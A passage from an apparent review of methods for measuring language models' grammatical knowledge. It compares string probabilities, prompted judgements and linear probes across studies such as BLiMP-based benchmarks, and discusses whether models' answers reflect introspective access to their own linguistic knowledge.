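The simplest score, LP(s), is the string probability of the sentence by itself, calculated as the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens.

Ide and colleagues, in *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*, added a score that places the sentence after a fixed text T, called a template:

LP_T(s) = log P(T) + Σ log P(sₜ | T, s₁ … sₜ₋₁)

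They also turned the yes/no question into a score. If q(s) is a prompt that asks whether sentence s is acceptable, the normalized probability of "Yes" is

Y(s) = P(Yes | q(s)) / [P(Yes | q(s)) + P(No | q(s))]

The division removes the probability that goes to other replies, such as "The" or "Sure". *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) uses all three scores. Its template is "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable", and its prompt turns the same words into a question. The model gets a pair right if the grammatical sentence has the higher score.

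Here is the keys sentence with its ungrammatical partner, using invented probabilities and natural logarithms:

| Score | "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" | "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence alone | −26.9 | −27.9 | 1.0 |
| Sentence after the template | −57.5 | −59.6 | 2.1 |
| Normalized "Yes" | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

In the first row, the five opening words add −20.0 to the log probability of each sentence. "Are" has a probability of 6%, which adds −2.8, and "is" has a probability of 2%, which adds −3.9. The last three words add −4.1 after "are" and −4.0 after "is".

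In the second row, the template contributes −30.0 to both sentences, so it affects the comparison only by changing the probabilities of the words after it. Because the template introduces the sentence as grammatical, the probability of "are" rises to 9% and that of "is" falls to 1%. The opening words now contribute −21.0, and the contribution of the last three words is unchanged.

In the third row, the model gives "Yes" 30% and "No" 10% when asked about the grammatical sentence, and 24% and 12% when asked about the ungrammatical one. It passes on all three scores, even though it would answer "Yes" for both sentences.

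### Hu and Levy's four tasks

Hu and Levy compared direct probability measurements with prompts on four tasks:

| Task | Material | Question in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the last word | 384 simple factual sentences and 222 news items | What word comes next? |
| Compare two words | 395 pairs such as "The archer released the arrow/interview" | Which word is more likely to come next? |
| Judge one sentence | 735 minimal pairs, one sentence at a time | Is this a good sentence? |
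| Compare two sentences | The same 735 pairs | Which sentence is better? |

Each task had three metalinguistic prompts: a short question, an instruction to a "helpful writing assistant", and a longer question that quoted the material first and ended with "Answer:". The six models were three sizes of Google's Flan-T5, from 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series.

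The direct measurement nearly always gave the best result. The exceptions included the smallest Flan-T5, which predicted last words best with the instruction.

Hu and Levy also checked whether the two methods agreed item by item. For each pair, they calculated how strongly the model preferred one option, both from string probabilities and from its prompted answer, then correlated the two figures. The correlation weakened as the task moved from predicting a word to comparing sentences, and as more text in the prompt separated the quoted material from the answer.

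How the prompt ends may explain part of this pattern. In the word-prediction task, the short question comes first and the prompt ends with the unfinished sentence, so a model can do well by ignoring the question and continuing the sentence. With the longer question, the prompt ends with "Answer:", so the model has to use the question. The close agreement under the short question is therefore weak evidence that the models understood it.

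The direct scores for Flan-T5 are also a substitute for the usual left-to-right string probability. Flan-T5 learned to fill gaps in text, so Hu and Levy hid each word of a sentence in turn and added up the log probabilities the model gave to the hidden words.

A small test in Mandarin Chinese had the opposite result. When the task was to compare two sentences, GPT-3.5 scored about 80% with prompts and about 60% with direct measurement. Hu and Levy suggest that a model trained mainly on English may need some Chinese text before it can assign sensible probabilities to a Chinese sentence, and that the prompts supplied that text. If so, direct measurement underestimated what the model knew.

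### Small models and the cost of answering questions

Developmental psychologists use the term "task demands" for parts of a test that are difficult for reasons unrelated to the ability it measures. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it but can't yet talk, so a test that required speech would underestimate what they know. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, distinguish such demands from ordinary difficulty. For example, larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, whereas turning the sums into word problems adds a task demand.

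Hu and Frank predicted that task demands would hurt weak models more than strong ones. They tested 13 base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The grammar tests used 650 pairs from BLiMP and a second set of minimal pairs. For these pairs, they compared results based on string probabilities with the models' answers to a prompt that asked which of two sentences was more grammatically correct.

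They measured the gap between the methods in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the accuracy. This makes gaps comparable across accuracy levels, since a model at 95% has little room to improve. A fall from 80% to 50% is a gap of 1.39, and a fall from 95% to 90% is 0.75.

The gap was smaller in larger models, as predicted. The evidence was clear for predicting the last word of a passage (p = 0.005) but only just significant for grammar (p = 0.046). In two of the five model families, Pythia and OLMo, the grammar gap changed little with size because prompted accuracy stayed close to 50% at every size tested. Hu and Frank also followed one OLMo model through its training. Its direct predictions of the last word soon stopped improving, while its prompted predictions kept improving. All these results come from one prompt per task.

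Hu and Frank ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results, so some of the scores near 50% may come from models that always gave the same answer.

*Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,444 Ukrainian minimal pairs, presenting each pair in both orders, and counted how often each model chose the same sentence both times. A model choosing answer letters at random would choose the same sentence for about half of the pairs. Ten of the 19 models did so for fewer than 5% of the pairs, because they nearly always chose the same letter.

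Greater size alone did not make models' choices consistent. No base model chose the same sentence in both orders for more than a fifth of the pairs, and one with 12 billion parameters never did. The four models that did so for over 60% of the pairs were all instruction-tuned. Much of the task demand for base models may therefore come from having to choose between two labels.

### Templates and combined methods

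Ide and colleagues compared nine ways of scoring minimal pairs, using BLiMP for English and a similar benchmark, CLiMP, for Chinese. They used five versions of each template and prompt, and averaged the results. The table shows the BLiMP results for four of the methods. In the A/B method, the model saw both sentences in random order and had to write A or B.

| Model | Sentence alone | After template | A/B answer | Yes/No score |
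|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 79.6% | 84.4% | 77.4% | 73.6% |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 77.1% | 83.5% | 81.9% | 88.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, base | 82.5% | 84.0% | 76.5% | 84.1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, tuned | 82.3% | 83.5% | 80.5% | 84.0% |
| Qwen2 57B, base | 80.4% | 83.9% | 80.8% | 89.0% |
| Qwen2 57B, tuned | 79.7% | 80.1% | 82.5% | 86.8% |

The template helped every model, though it contained no information about any particular rule. Scoring the sentence without the template had therefore understated what the models had learned, just as a badly chosen prompt can.

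The Yes/No score was the best method for five of the six models in English. In Chinese, the template was best for all six, and the Yes/No score beat the bare sentence only for the base version of Qwen2.

Sentence length accounts for some of the difference between methods. Each additional token usually lowers a sentence's probability, which puts a grammatical sentence at a disadvantage if it has more tokens than its ungrammatical partner. Models did worse on such pairs with the template. A common length adjustment overcorrected, creating a bias toward longer sentences. Length had almost no effect on the Yes/No score.

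The two best methods also had different strengths. On BLiMP, the Yes/No score was better for subject–verb agreement and for binding, the rules that link words such as "herself" to the right noun, while the template was better for ellipsis and for quantifiers such as "all" and "every". Differences in sentence length didn't explain this, and Ide and colleagues did not identify the cause.

Combining the methods helped because they made different errors. Ide and colleagues took the majority of five verdicts on each pair, using different templates or prompts. For the base version of Qwen2, five Yes/No verdicts gave 89.5% accuracy, five template verdicts gave 84.3%, and three Yes/No verdicts with two template verdicts gave 90.2%. The small gain came from mixing the methods, since voting within a single method added almost nothing.

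Ide and colleagues note that 90.2% is 1.6 points above the human score. The human score they used, 88.6%, is the figure for individual people, though they describe it as a majority vote. The actual majority-vote score is 96.4%, well above that of the combined methods.

Models had difficulty under both methods when the two sentences in a pair contained the same words in a different order, as in "What reports did Rose hate and James find?" and "What did Rose hate reports and James find?" Their average accuracy was 71.6% on such pairs and 87.9% on the rest. People were also less accurate on these pairs, but the difference was smaller (83.1% against 89.7%). The wording of the question is less likely to explain a model's failure under both methods than a failure under prompting alone.

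### Newer models that do better when asked

White and Arase rebuilt BLiMP's 67 contrasts with words of controlled frequency. They made 1,000 pairs for each contrast with common words, 1,000 with rare words and 1,000 with very rare ones. A typical word in the last group, such as "flounced", occurs about once in 14 million words of English. These are average accuracies over the three groups for eight of their ten models:

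| Model | Sentence alone | After template | Yes/No score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, base | 77.3% | 78.8% | 52.9% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 78.1% | 80.7% | 73.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B, base | 77.4% | 80.0% | 81.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B, tuned | 58.9% | 66.2% | 88.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 75.3% | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, tuned | 76.4% | 81.1% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, base | 76.6% | 79.5% | 85.9% |
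| Qwen2.5 72B, tuned | 75.2% | 78.0% | 87.2% |

A researcher would draw opposite conclusions about the methods from the small base Gemma model and the large tuned one. The small model scores 18 points higher than the large one on sentence probability, but 35 points lower on the Yes/No score, where it is close to chance. Its normalized probability of "Yes" differed by about 0.01 or less on average between the grammatical and ungrammatical versions of a sentence.

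The large tuned Gemma clearly has information about grammar that its sentence probabilities don't reflect. On pairs with very rare words, its log probability for the grammatical sentence was higher by 2.58 on average, almost the same as the base model's 2.62. But it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in only 58% of pairs, compared with 76% for the base model. Instruction tuning seems to have added large differences in sentence probability that are unrelated to grammar. White and Arase suggest that the probability of a bare sentence in a tuned model may partly reflect the style and format of dialogue.

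They also write that instruction tuning consistently lowers accuracy measured by sentence probability, but their own table shows a small rise for Llama, from 75.3% to 76.4%. In Babarytskyi and colleagues' Ukrainian test, this accuracy fell in five of six comparisons between a base model and its tuned version, by as much as 10.6 points. Such falls are common but vary greatly in size, and Gemma's fall of 18.5 points is unusually large.

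The choice of method also affects conclusions about what makes grammar difficult. In the "drop argument" contrast, the model has to know which verbs can appear without an object. For example, "The children were eating" is fine, but "The children were devouring" needs an object. These are averages for six base models on that contrast and two others:

| Contrast | Method | Common words | Very rare words |
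|---|---|---|---|
| Drop argument | Sentence alone | 66.6% | 65.0% |
| Drop argument | Yes/No score | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Causative verbs | Sentence alone | 73.3% | 73.2% |
| Causative verbs | Yes/No score | 93.1% | 83.9% |
| Agreement with regular plurals | Sentence alone | 91.1% | 87.4% |
| Agreement with regular plurals | Yes/No score | 95.8% | 96.7% |

For drop argument, rare words lower the Yes/No score by more than 14 points but barely change the sentence probability score, so a researcher who used only sentence probability would conclude that rare words hardly matter. The stable score does not indicate more robust knowledge, because it was already 20 points below the Yes/No score with common words and had less room to fall. For plural agreement, only the sentence probability score declines.

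Problems with the test items explain some of the models' declines. Three English speakers judged a sample of the pairs, including pairs from eight contrasts on which models had declined. On those contrasts, the speakers couldn't decide in 16% of their judgements of pairs with common words and 33% of their judgements of pairs with very rare words. Unknown words accounted for 2% of the undecided judgements with common words and 54% of those with very rare words. When White and Arase kept only the pairs that at least two speakers judged as intended, the models' decline on those contrasts shrank from 6.7 to 4.2 points.

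### How the scoring rule can change the winner

Hu and Levy's single-sentence results are not directly comparable with White and Arase's, although both used yes/no questions. Hu and Levy counted an answer as correct if "Yes" was more probable than "No" for a grammatical sentence, or less probable for an ungrammatical one. Their accuracy therefore depends on the model's bias towards either answer as well as its ability to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. White and Arase counted a pair as correct if the grammatical sentence had the higher normalized probability of "Yes", which cancels out a constant bias towards "Yes".

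In the keys example, the model's scores for the two sentences were 0.75 and 0.67. The model got the pair right under White and Arase's rule, but it got only the grammatical sentence right under Hu and Levy's. If every pair in a test had these scores, the model would get 100% under White and Arase's rule and a balanced accuracy of 50% under Hu and Levy's.

Hu and Levy's direct test was also easier than their prompted test in this task. The direct test only required a model to rank the two sentences in each pair correctly, while the prompted test required it to classify each sentence correctly against a fixed threshold. This difference affects their item-by-item correlations less, because for those they compared the probability of "Yes" between the two sentences.

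Forced choices have a similar problem, and Babarytskyi and colleagues' results for the base model Gemma 3 12B let us calculate its effect. The model's accuracy was 80.1% by sentence probability and 84.6% by prompting. For the prompted score, they added the evidence from both orders of a pair and checked whether the total favoured the standard sentence, much as Pasternak did.

The model chose the same sentence in both orders for 19.2% of the pairs, and was always right. For the other 80.8%, it was right in one order and wrong in the other. If each order counted separately, as in the studies by Hu and Levy and by Hu and Frank, its accuracy would be 19.2% plus half of 80.8%, or 59.6%. Prompting is therefore 4.5 points more accurate than sentence probability under one scoring rule and 20.5 points less accurate under the other.

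A constant preference for one position cancels when the two orders are added, and a model that ignored the sentences would score about 50%. This makes it hard to attribute the 84.6% to such a preference, as Babarytskyi and colleagues do. The higher figure measures the information in the model's answer probabilities, while the lower one is based on the answers a user would receive.

Scoring can't explain all of the change since 2023. Ide and colleagues' A/B method didn't correct for a preference for one letter, yet it did better on BLiMP than the probability of the bare sentence for three of their six models. A corrected score also doesn't guarantee that prompting will do better than string probabilities. Pasternak's yes/no rule is equivalent to White and Arase's, because comparing normalized probabilities of "Yes" is the same as comparing the ratios of "Yes" to "No". Yet his rule was the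 weakest of the methods he tried on his material.

### When string probability can stand for grammaticality

Hu and colleagues used a model of how text arises to work out when comparing the string probabilities of minimal pairs is a fair test of grammar. In their model, a speaker has a message and expresses it with or without an error.

Let s be a grammatical sentence that expresses the message m, and let s′ be the same sentence with one error. Speakers usually express their messages correctly, so the probability of the grammatical sentence is close to the probability of its message:

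log P(s) ≈ log P(m)

The ungrammatical sentence appears when a speaker has nearly the same message and makes that particular error. If ε is the chance of an error,

log P(s′) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + log A

Here A reflects how many different errors are possible and how common the messages of neighbouring sentences are. Subtracting one line from the other removes the message:

log P(s) − log P(s′) ≈ −log ε − log A

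With an error rate of 1% and an A of 0.05, the difference is about 7.6, whether the message is an everyday remark or something nobody has ever said.

This assumes that errors are rare, and about equally rare for all messages. It also assumes that the ungrammatical sentence isn't close to a different and much more common message. Hu and colleagues give "Cordelia went to the store herself" and "He went to the store herself" as an example of a bad comparison. The second is ungrammatical, but sentences about "he" are so much more common than sentences about Cordelia that a good model could reasonably give the ungrammatical sentence the higher probability.

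Hu and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese:

- The log probabilities of the two sentences in a pair should rise and fall together, because they share a message. They did, and the relation was generally weaker when the two sentences differed more in meaning.
- A larger difference in log probability should go with a larger difference in human acceptability ratings. It did in both languages. The relation weakened for less closely matched pairs in English, but not clearly in Chinese.
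- Probability should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when they don't come in pairs, because their messages vary so much. It did.

The third test measured how often a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. Guessing would give 50%. Neither GPT-2 nor Llama 3 70B exceeded 75% with any of five versions of the score, some of which corrected for length or word frequency. On matched pairs, the same models were right about 80% of the time.

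Leivada and colleagues argued that if probability reflects grammar, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu and colleagues reply that no such threshold should exist, even for a model with perfect grammar. Grammatical sentences can be any length, and their probability falls towards zero as they get longer. For any ungrammatical sentence with nonzero probability, there are therefore infinitely many less probable grammatical sentences.

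White and Arase's results support the claim that the message's effect on probability cancels out when the two sentences in a pair are compared. Log probability fell by an average of 2.58 per word from their most common words to their rarest, which is a very large drop over a whole sentence. Yet the base models' accuracy, measured by sentence probability, fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 points from the common-word pairs to the very rare ones. Both sentences in each pair became less probable, and the more probable one usually stayed the same.

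### Objections to string probability as the true measure

The theory assumes that the model's probabilities resemble those of real text. This is reasonable for base models, the only kind Hu and colleagues tested. Instruction tuning changes the probabilities for other purposes, so they may no longer reflect grammar. This might explain the tuned Gemma's 58.9%.

Even a base model can assign a higher probability to a form that grammar books reject. Standard Ukrainian requires the vocative form of a name when a speaker addresses someone, so "Oleh" becomes "Olezhe". Babarytskyi and colleagues found that their models gave the standard form the higher probability in only 15.3% of pairs, compared with 95.1% for subject–verb agreement. The vocative is often slightly longer, but correcting for length raised the figure only to 32.3%.

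The models also preferred some non-standard expressions borrowed from Russian, often the ones that Ukrainian speakers use most. These "errors" are common, which violates the theory's assumption that errors are rare. Another interpretation is that the probabilities accurately reflect usage, which is not what the test measures.

A prompt can ask about the standard explicitly. Lapa, one of the models tested, is a version of Gemma 3 12B with further training on Ukrainian and on instructions. It assigned the vocative sentence the higher probability in 58% of the vocative pairs. When the prompt asked which sentence followed the norms of standard Ukrainian, Lapa scored 98.6% on the whole test, or about 20 errors in 1,444 pairs. Even if all of those errors involved the vocative, it would still have chosen the standard form in about 93% of the 300 vocative pairs. Its probabilities alone would have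 suggested that it hadn't properly learned the rule.

Hu and Levy propose that string probabilities show a model's competence (its underlying knowledge), while prompted answers show its performance (what it does with that knowledge in a particular situation). The linguist Roni Katzir rejects this distinction for language models. He argues that a person who makes a slip can recover with more time, but a model's output follows directly from what it has learned, so its failures are failures of competence. Hu and Levy answer that a model can also recover, for instance when the prompt includes examples or leaves room for reasoning.

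Pasternak doubts that probabilities deserve the special status Hu and Levy give them. He compares string probability to a test of production and prompting to a test of comprehension, since a prompted model has to interpret a sentence it is given. A model could understand a construction it would rarely produce.

His experiments tested emphasis. For example, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is an appropriate reply to "Who did Phil give a book to?", but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is not. Across 282 such pairs and eight ways of marking emphasis, string probability scored above chance for all 17 models and higher than prompting for the smaller ones. Forced choice scored much higher than string probability for several larger Gemma 4 models, and the highest score, 95.3%, came from a forced-choice prompt with the tuned Gemma 4 31B. Song and colleagues had earlier found a small advantage for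 prompts in sufficiently large models.

Pasternak suggests that the models rarely add capitals or bold type unless asked, which makes the probabilities of both sentences low and hard to compare. To test this, he replaced the usual markers with random symbols, as in "Lucy only $:#swam#:$ yesterday". Accuracy by string probability fell more than accuracy by forced choice. Forced choice was significantly better in 12 cases, up from 5.

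This supports Pasternak's explanation, but the tuned Gemma 4 31B also did badly by sentence probability on White and Arase's sentences, which contain no unusual emphasis. Its poor string probabilities may therefore have contributed to the gap in his experiment, although he measured each sentence as a reply in a conversation, while White and Arase measured sentences on their own. Running Pasternak's pairs on the base versions of the same models would help to separate the two explanations.

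String probability can also miss some of what a base model has learned. Wang and colleagues trained a probe on English sentences, and it beat string probability both in English and in other languages.

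## Tests of whether a model's answers report its own linguistic knowledge

A model can answer a question about grammar correctly without using whatever makes it write "are" after "the keys to the cabinet". Its training text states many times that a verb agrees with its subject, and the model can apply that rule as it would any other fact. Pasternak compares such knowledge to knowing a bread recipe or a chess opening. Even base models could have learned it, since, as Li and Kim (2026) point out in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, their training text may include language lessons and research papers on grammaticality, including the BLiMP paper.

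Linguists usually take a native speaker's judgement of a sentence as evidence of the grammar the speaker uses in conversation. This assumes a kind of self-knowledge that philosophers call privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of knowing whether you are hungry without observing your own behaviour, as other people would have to.

A model's report about itself can be correct without privileged access. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues count a model as introspecting only if its process for reporting on itself is more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. In their experiments, models wrote a sentence and then estimated their own temperature setting. A model asked for a "factual" sentence generally reported a low temperature, but a different model shown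 the same request and sentence could estimate the temperature just as well.

### Two preference scores for each pair

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) applied similar reasoning to grammar. The study tested 21 open-weight models from four families, with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. It used 670 minimal pairs from BLiMP, ten for each contrast, and 378 pairs from *Linguistic Inquiry* in which the two sentences differ by one word.

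The direct score measures how strongly a model's string probabilities favour the grammatical sentence, S₁, over the ungrammatical one, S₂:

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

The metalinguistic score measures the same preference in the model's answers to a prompt. The model sees the pair once with S₁ as option 1 (prompt p₁) and once with S₁ as option 2 (prompt p₂), and the score is the average over both orders:

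ΔMeta = ½ [log P("1" | p₁) − log P("2" | p₁) + log P("2" | p₂) − log P("1" | p₂)]

A score above zero means the pair passes Pasternak's rule for forced choices, and the size of the score measures how strongly the model prefers the grammatical sentence.

Song, Hu and Mahowald used eight wordings:

| Subject of the question | Choosing between two sentences | Judging one sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Which sentence is a better English sentence? | none |
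| Grammaticality | Which sentence is grammatically correct? | Is the following sentence grammatical in English? |
| Acceptability | Which sentence is more acceptable? | Is the following sentence acceptable in English? |
| Production | Which sentence are you more likely to produce? | Would you produce the following sentence in English? |
| Production by a model | Which sentence are you, as a large language model, more likely to produce? | none |

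For the single-sentence questions, ΔMeta is the difference between the two sentences' scores. Only the production questions are about the model itself, and a model could answer the others perfectly from the information in a grammar book.

### High accuracy, low agreement

Every model scored above chance with both methods. The regression that Song, Hu and Mahowald fitted to the results implies these accuracies, if it measures size in billions of parameters and uses natural logarithms:

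| Parameters | String probability | Prompted answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 84% | 76% |
| 7 billion | 85% | 83% |
| 70 billion | 85% | 89% |
| 405 billion | 86% | 93% |

They report that models with fewer than 70 billion parameters scored higher when tested by string probability and larger ones scored higher when prompted, although the fitted curves cross at about 14 billion. Size may not be the only cause. The OLMo models, which have 7 or 13 billion parameters, are all base models, while Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 70B are included only in instruction-tuned versions. White and Arase found that instruction tuning can raise prompted scores and lower string-probability scores.

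The two methods often disagreed about the same pair, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25 across models and wordings. If both methods chose the grammatical sentence in 85% of pairs, a kappa of 0.25 would mean that they agreed on 81% of pairs, compared with 74.5% by chance. Each method would be right on nearly two thirds of the pairs that the other got wrong.

Song, Hu and Mahowald plotted each of the eight question wordings as a separate line but averaged over them in the main analysis, and did not tabulate a result for each. Asking a model what it would produce did not bring its answers into close agreement with its probabilities. However, only three of the wordings asked this, so a small benefit from them would be hard to see in an average over all eight.

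### Comparing a model with its near-twins

A model could have privileged access even when agreement is low, because its answers could still match its own probabilities better than they match any other model's. Song, Hu and Mahowald tested this by correlating model A's ΔMeta scores with A's own ΔDirect scores and with those of another model, B.

If B comes from another company, A's answers may predict A's probabilities better than B's because the two models learned different things from different data. The fairest comparison is with a near-identical model. Such models exist for OLMo 2, whose developers trained several versions on the same data in different orders.

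The researchers focused on 294 contested pairs, leaving out those on which more than 95% of models gave the same answer. They also tested word prediction by having each model choose between two words to continue a text. Some texts came from Wikipedia or recent news. Others were nonsense sentences or random strings of words, which have no right continuation, so two models can't agree merely because both have found it.

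The regression results for the OLMo models give these average correlations:

| Material | Answers and another OLMo model's probabilities | Answers and the model's own probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Contested grammar pairs | 0.145 | 0.134 |
| All grammar pairs | 0.362 | 0.363 |
| Wikipedia | 0.354 | 0.361 |
| News | 0.395 | 0.398 |
| Nonsense sentences | 0.155 | 0.161 |
| Random words | 0.180 | 0.188 |

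Across all 21 models, a model's answers on the contested pairs predicted its own probabilities only slightly better than those of unrelated models, with a correlation about 0.03 higher. After Song, Hu and Mahowald allowed for how similar two models' probabilities were, the correlation was about 0.05 *higher* for unrelated models than for the model itself, whereas privileged access would have made it lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. An analysis limited to the largest models also found no advantage for self-prediction.

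On the contested pairs, no correlation between answers and probabilities exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model. A model's own probabilities therefore accounted for at most about 6% of the variation in its answers. This is strong evidence against a close link between the two.

The evidence against a weak link is less decisive. Suppose a model's answers correlate at 0.25 with its own preferences, and those preferences correlate at 0.95 with its twin's. If the answers have no other connection to the twin, they will correlate with the twin's preferences at about 0.24, and a test on 294 pairs could easily miss a difference of 0.01. Song, Hu and Mahowald acknowledge that their result is null and that another setting, such as larger closed models, might produce a positive result.

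In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, including details such as the second character of a reply. A model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, but only on simple tasks. Song, Hu and Mahowald object that the experiment did not control for how similar the two models were initially. They also argue that, because it involved special training, it doesn't show that ordinary models can introspect. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the evidence on privileged access as mixed.

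### A grammaticality probe

A trained probe provides evidence about grammar without relying on the model's answers or directly on its string probabilities. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on the internal state at the last token of each sentence, usually the full stop. The probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the state by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability that the sentence is grammatical. They tested six base models with 1 billion to 9 billion parameters.

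The table shows, for Google's Gemma-2-9B, how often a randomly chosen acceptable sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen unacceptable one. Guessing would give 50%. The probe was trained only on English.

| Language of the test | String probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| English (BLiMP) | 58% | 79% |
| Swedish | 66% | 83% |
| Dutch | 63% | 73% |
| Italian | 56% | 70% |
| Russian | 47% | 65% |
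| Japanese | 59% | 70% |
| Chinese | 58% | 67% |

This measure compares sentences with unrelated messages, which puts string probability at a disadvantage. The gap was smaller on matched pairs in BLiMP, where the effect of the message largely cancels out. The probe scored 88% on these pairs and string probability scored 75%. On Dutch pairs, string probability did better than the probe for all four models tested (86% to 84% for Gemma-2-9B). It also did better for all six models on English pairs that test ellipsis.

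The probe was worse than string probability at separating plausible sentences such as "The actor won the award" from implausible ones such as "The actor won the battle". Its scores correlated only weakly with string probability (rank correlations between 0.23 and 0.31 on BLiMP), and adding string probability to its input did not consistently improve results.

Wang and colleagues also asked the same models whether each sentence was acceptable, with solved examples in the prompt. The probe was more accurate than the prompted answers for every model and English dataset. This comparison puts prompting at a disadvantage because base models answer questions poorly. The scoring rule also took whichever of "Yes" and "No" was more probable as the answer, which does not correct for a bias toward either one.

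### Did the model or the probe learn the task?

A probe can learn a task from its labelled training examples. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe that learns to answer "verb" whenever the model's internal state comes from the word "walk". This probe needs only the word's identity from the model, so it would do well on most sentences even if the model did not represent verbs as a category.

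Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. In a control task, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag and keeps it the same wherever the word occurs. "Walk" might always be a preposition and "table" always an adverb. No model can have learned these tags from ordinary text, so a probe that reproduces them must have memorised them. The measure is

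selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, a model from 2018, to predict either real tags or random ones. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes did almost equally well on real tags, but the network's score is much weaker evidence about ELMo because the network could memorise even random tags.

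Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the choice between a model that encodes the structure and a probe that learns the task. A model computes its internal states from the sentence, so the states can't contain more information about the tags than the sentence does. In the notation of information theory, with T for the tags, R for the states and S for the sentence,

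I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

To measure how much information a model's states contain, a researcher should use the most accurate probe available, since a weaker one will underestimate it. But by that measure the original sentence already contains all of the information, so we would learn nothing about the model by probing its states. The states differ from the sentence in how easily the information can be extracted, which Pimentel and colleagues say needs a formal definition. Ease of extraction is therefore still a reason to prefer simple probes. Researchers also continue to use control tasks, as in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026).

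Li and colleagues designed their 2022 prompting method to keep a probe's own learning out of the results, and its low score on the random copy of GPT-2 suggested that it did. But when they ran a control task, they got the opposite result:

| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Selectivity | Random tags, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with trained tokens | 94.3% | 74.5% | 19.8 | 7.7% |
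| Neural-network probe | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 | 45.7% |
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 | 35.8% |

The prompt had the lowest selectivity of the three methods. It reproduced three quarters of the random tags with the trained model but hardly any with the random model, so how well it memorised them depended on the model as well as the prompt. Li and colleagues conclude that control tasks do not isolate what a probe learns by itself.

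For grammaticality, a control task based on words wouldn't work, because the label applies to the whole sentence. Wang and colleagues report no control task, but the errors in their test sentences differed from the random damage in the probe's training sentences. A probe that had only learned to spot stray words would be little use on "The cats licked itself". The probe also couldn't have learned Russian grammar from English examples.

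Li and Kim left the probe very little room to learn. They averaged a model's internal states for grammatical sentences and for ungrammatical ones, and subtracted one average from the other:

θ = μ(grammatical) − μ(ungrammatical)

The probe is a single direction, θ, in the space of a model's internal states. It classifies a sentence as grammatical if θ · x is above zero, where x is the sentence's state after subtracting the overall mean. Li and Kim built the probe from example sentences in linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested it on BLiMP with 25 base models. They counted it as successful on a contrast if it beat probes built from shuffled labels by at least 5 points. It succeeded on 13% of the 67 contrasts for the smallest model, which has 14 million parameters, and on 94% for Qwen3-14B.

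They also checked whether the direction simply tracked string probability. They built probes from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so that a probe relying on probability would get the answers backwards. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points.

However, the probe's simplicity limited its performance. When Li and Kim compared the sentences of each BLiMP pair, the probe trailed string probability by as much as 13.4 points in small models and led by up to 6.9 points in larger ones. Some contrasts were easier to detect with the probe in nearly every model, and others were easier to detect with string probability. The probe transferred almost completely to other languages in the two Llama models but much less well in Qwen3-4B and one of the OLMo models. How a linear probe compares with string probability therefore depends on the probe, the model and the contrast.

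### When the three sources disagree

Take the ungrammatical sentence "The key to the cabinets are on the table". A researcher can ask the model whether it is grammatical, compare its string probability with that of the version with "is", and apply a probe. Here are four ways in which the results could differ, with a likely explanation for each:

| Prompted answer | String probability | Probe | Likely explanation |
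|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The model had trouble with the question or tends to say yes |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The model registers the error, but people often make this slip, so "are" is still probable |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The model applied a rule it had read about |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The model's outputs don't reflect the information, or the probe learned the distinction from its own training |

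A single sentence can't establish any of these explanations. If each source were right about 85% of sentences and their errors were unrelated, they would disagree on 38% of sentences by chance. The researcher has to check whether the same pattern recurs with other nouns and verbs, and whether the prompted answer stays the same when the prompt is reworded.

Even a consistent pattern in the third row would only suggest that the answers come from text about grammar, since a probe can miss information the model encodes. Changing the training text would be a more direct test. Li and Kim propose training a model on text with a controlled amount of material about language to study how internal representations of grammaticality develop. Such a model could also help explain prompted answers. If removing the material about language made the model's answers worse but left its string probabilities just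 as accurate, the answers probably came from that material.

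## Comparisons with human judges and annotators

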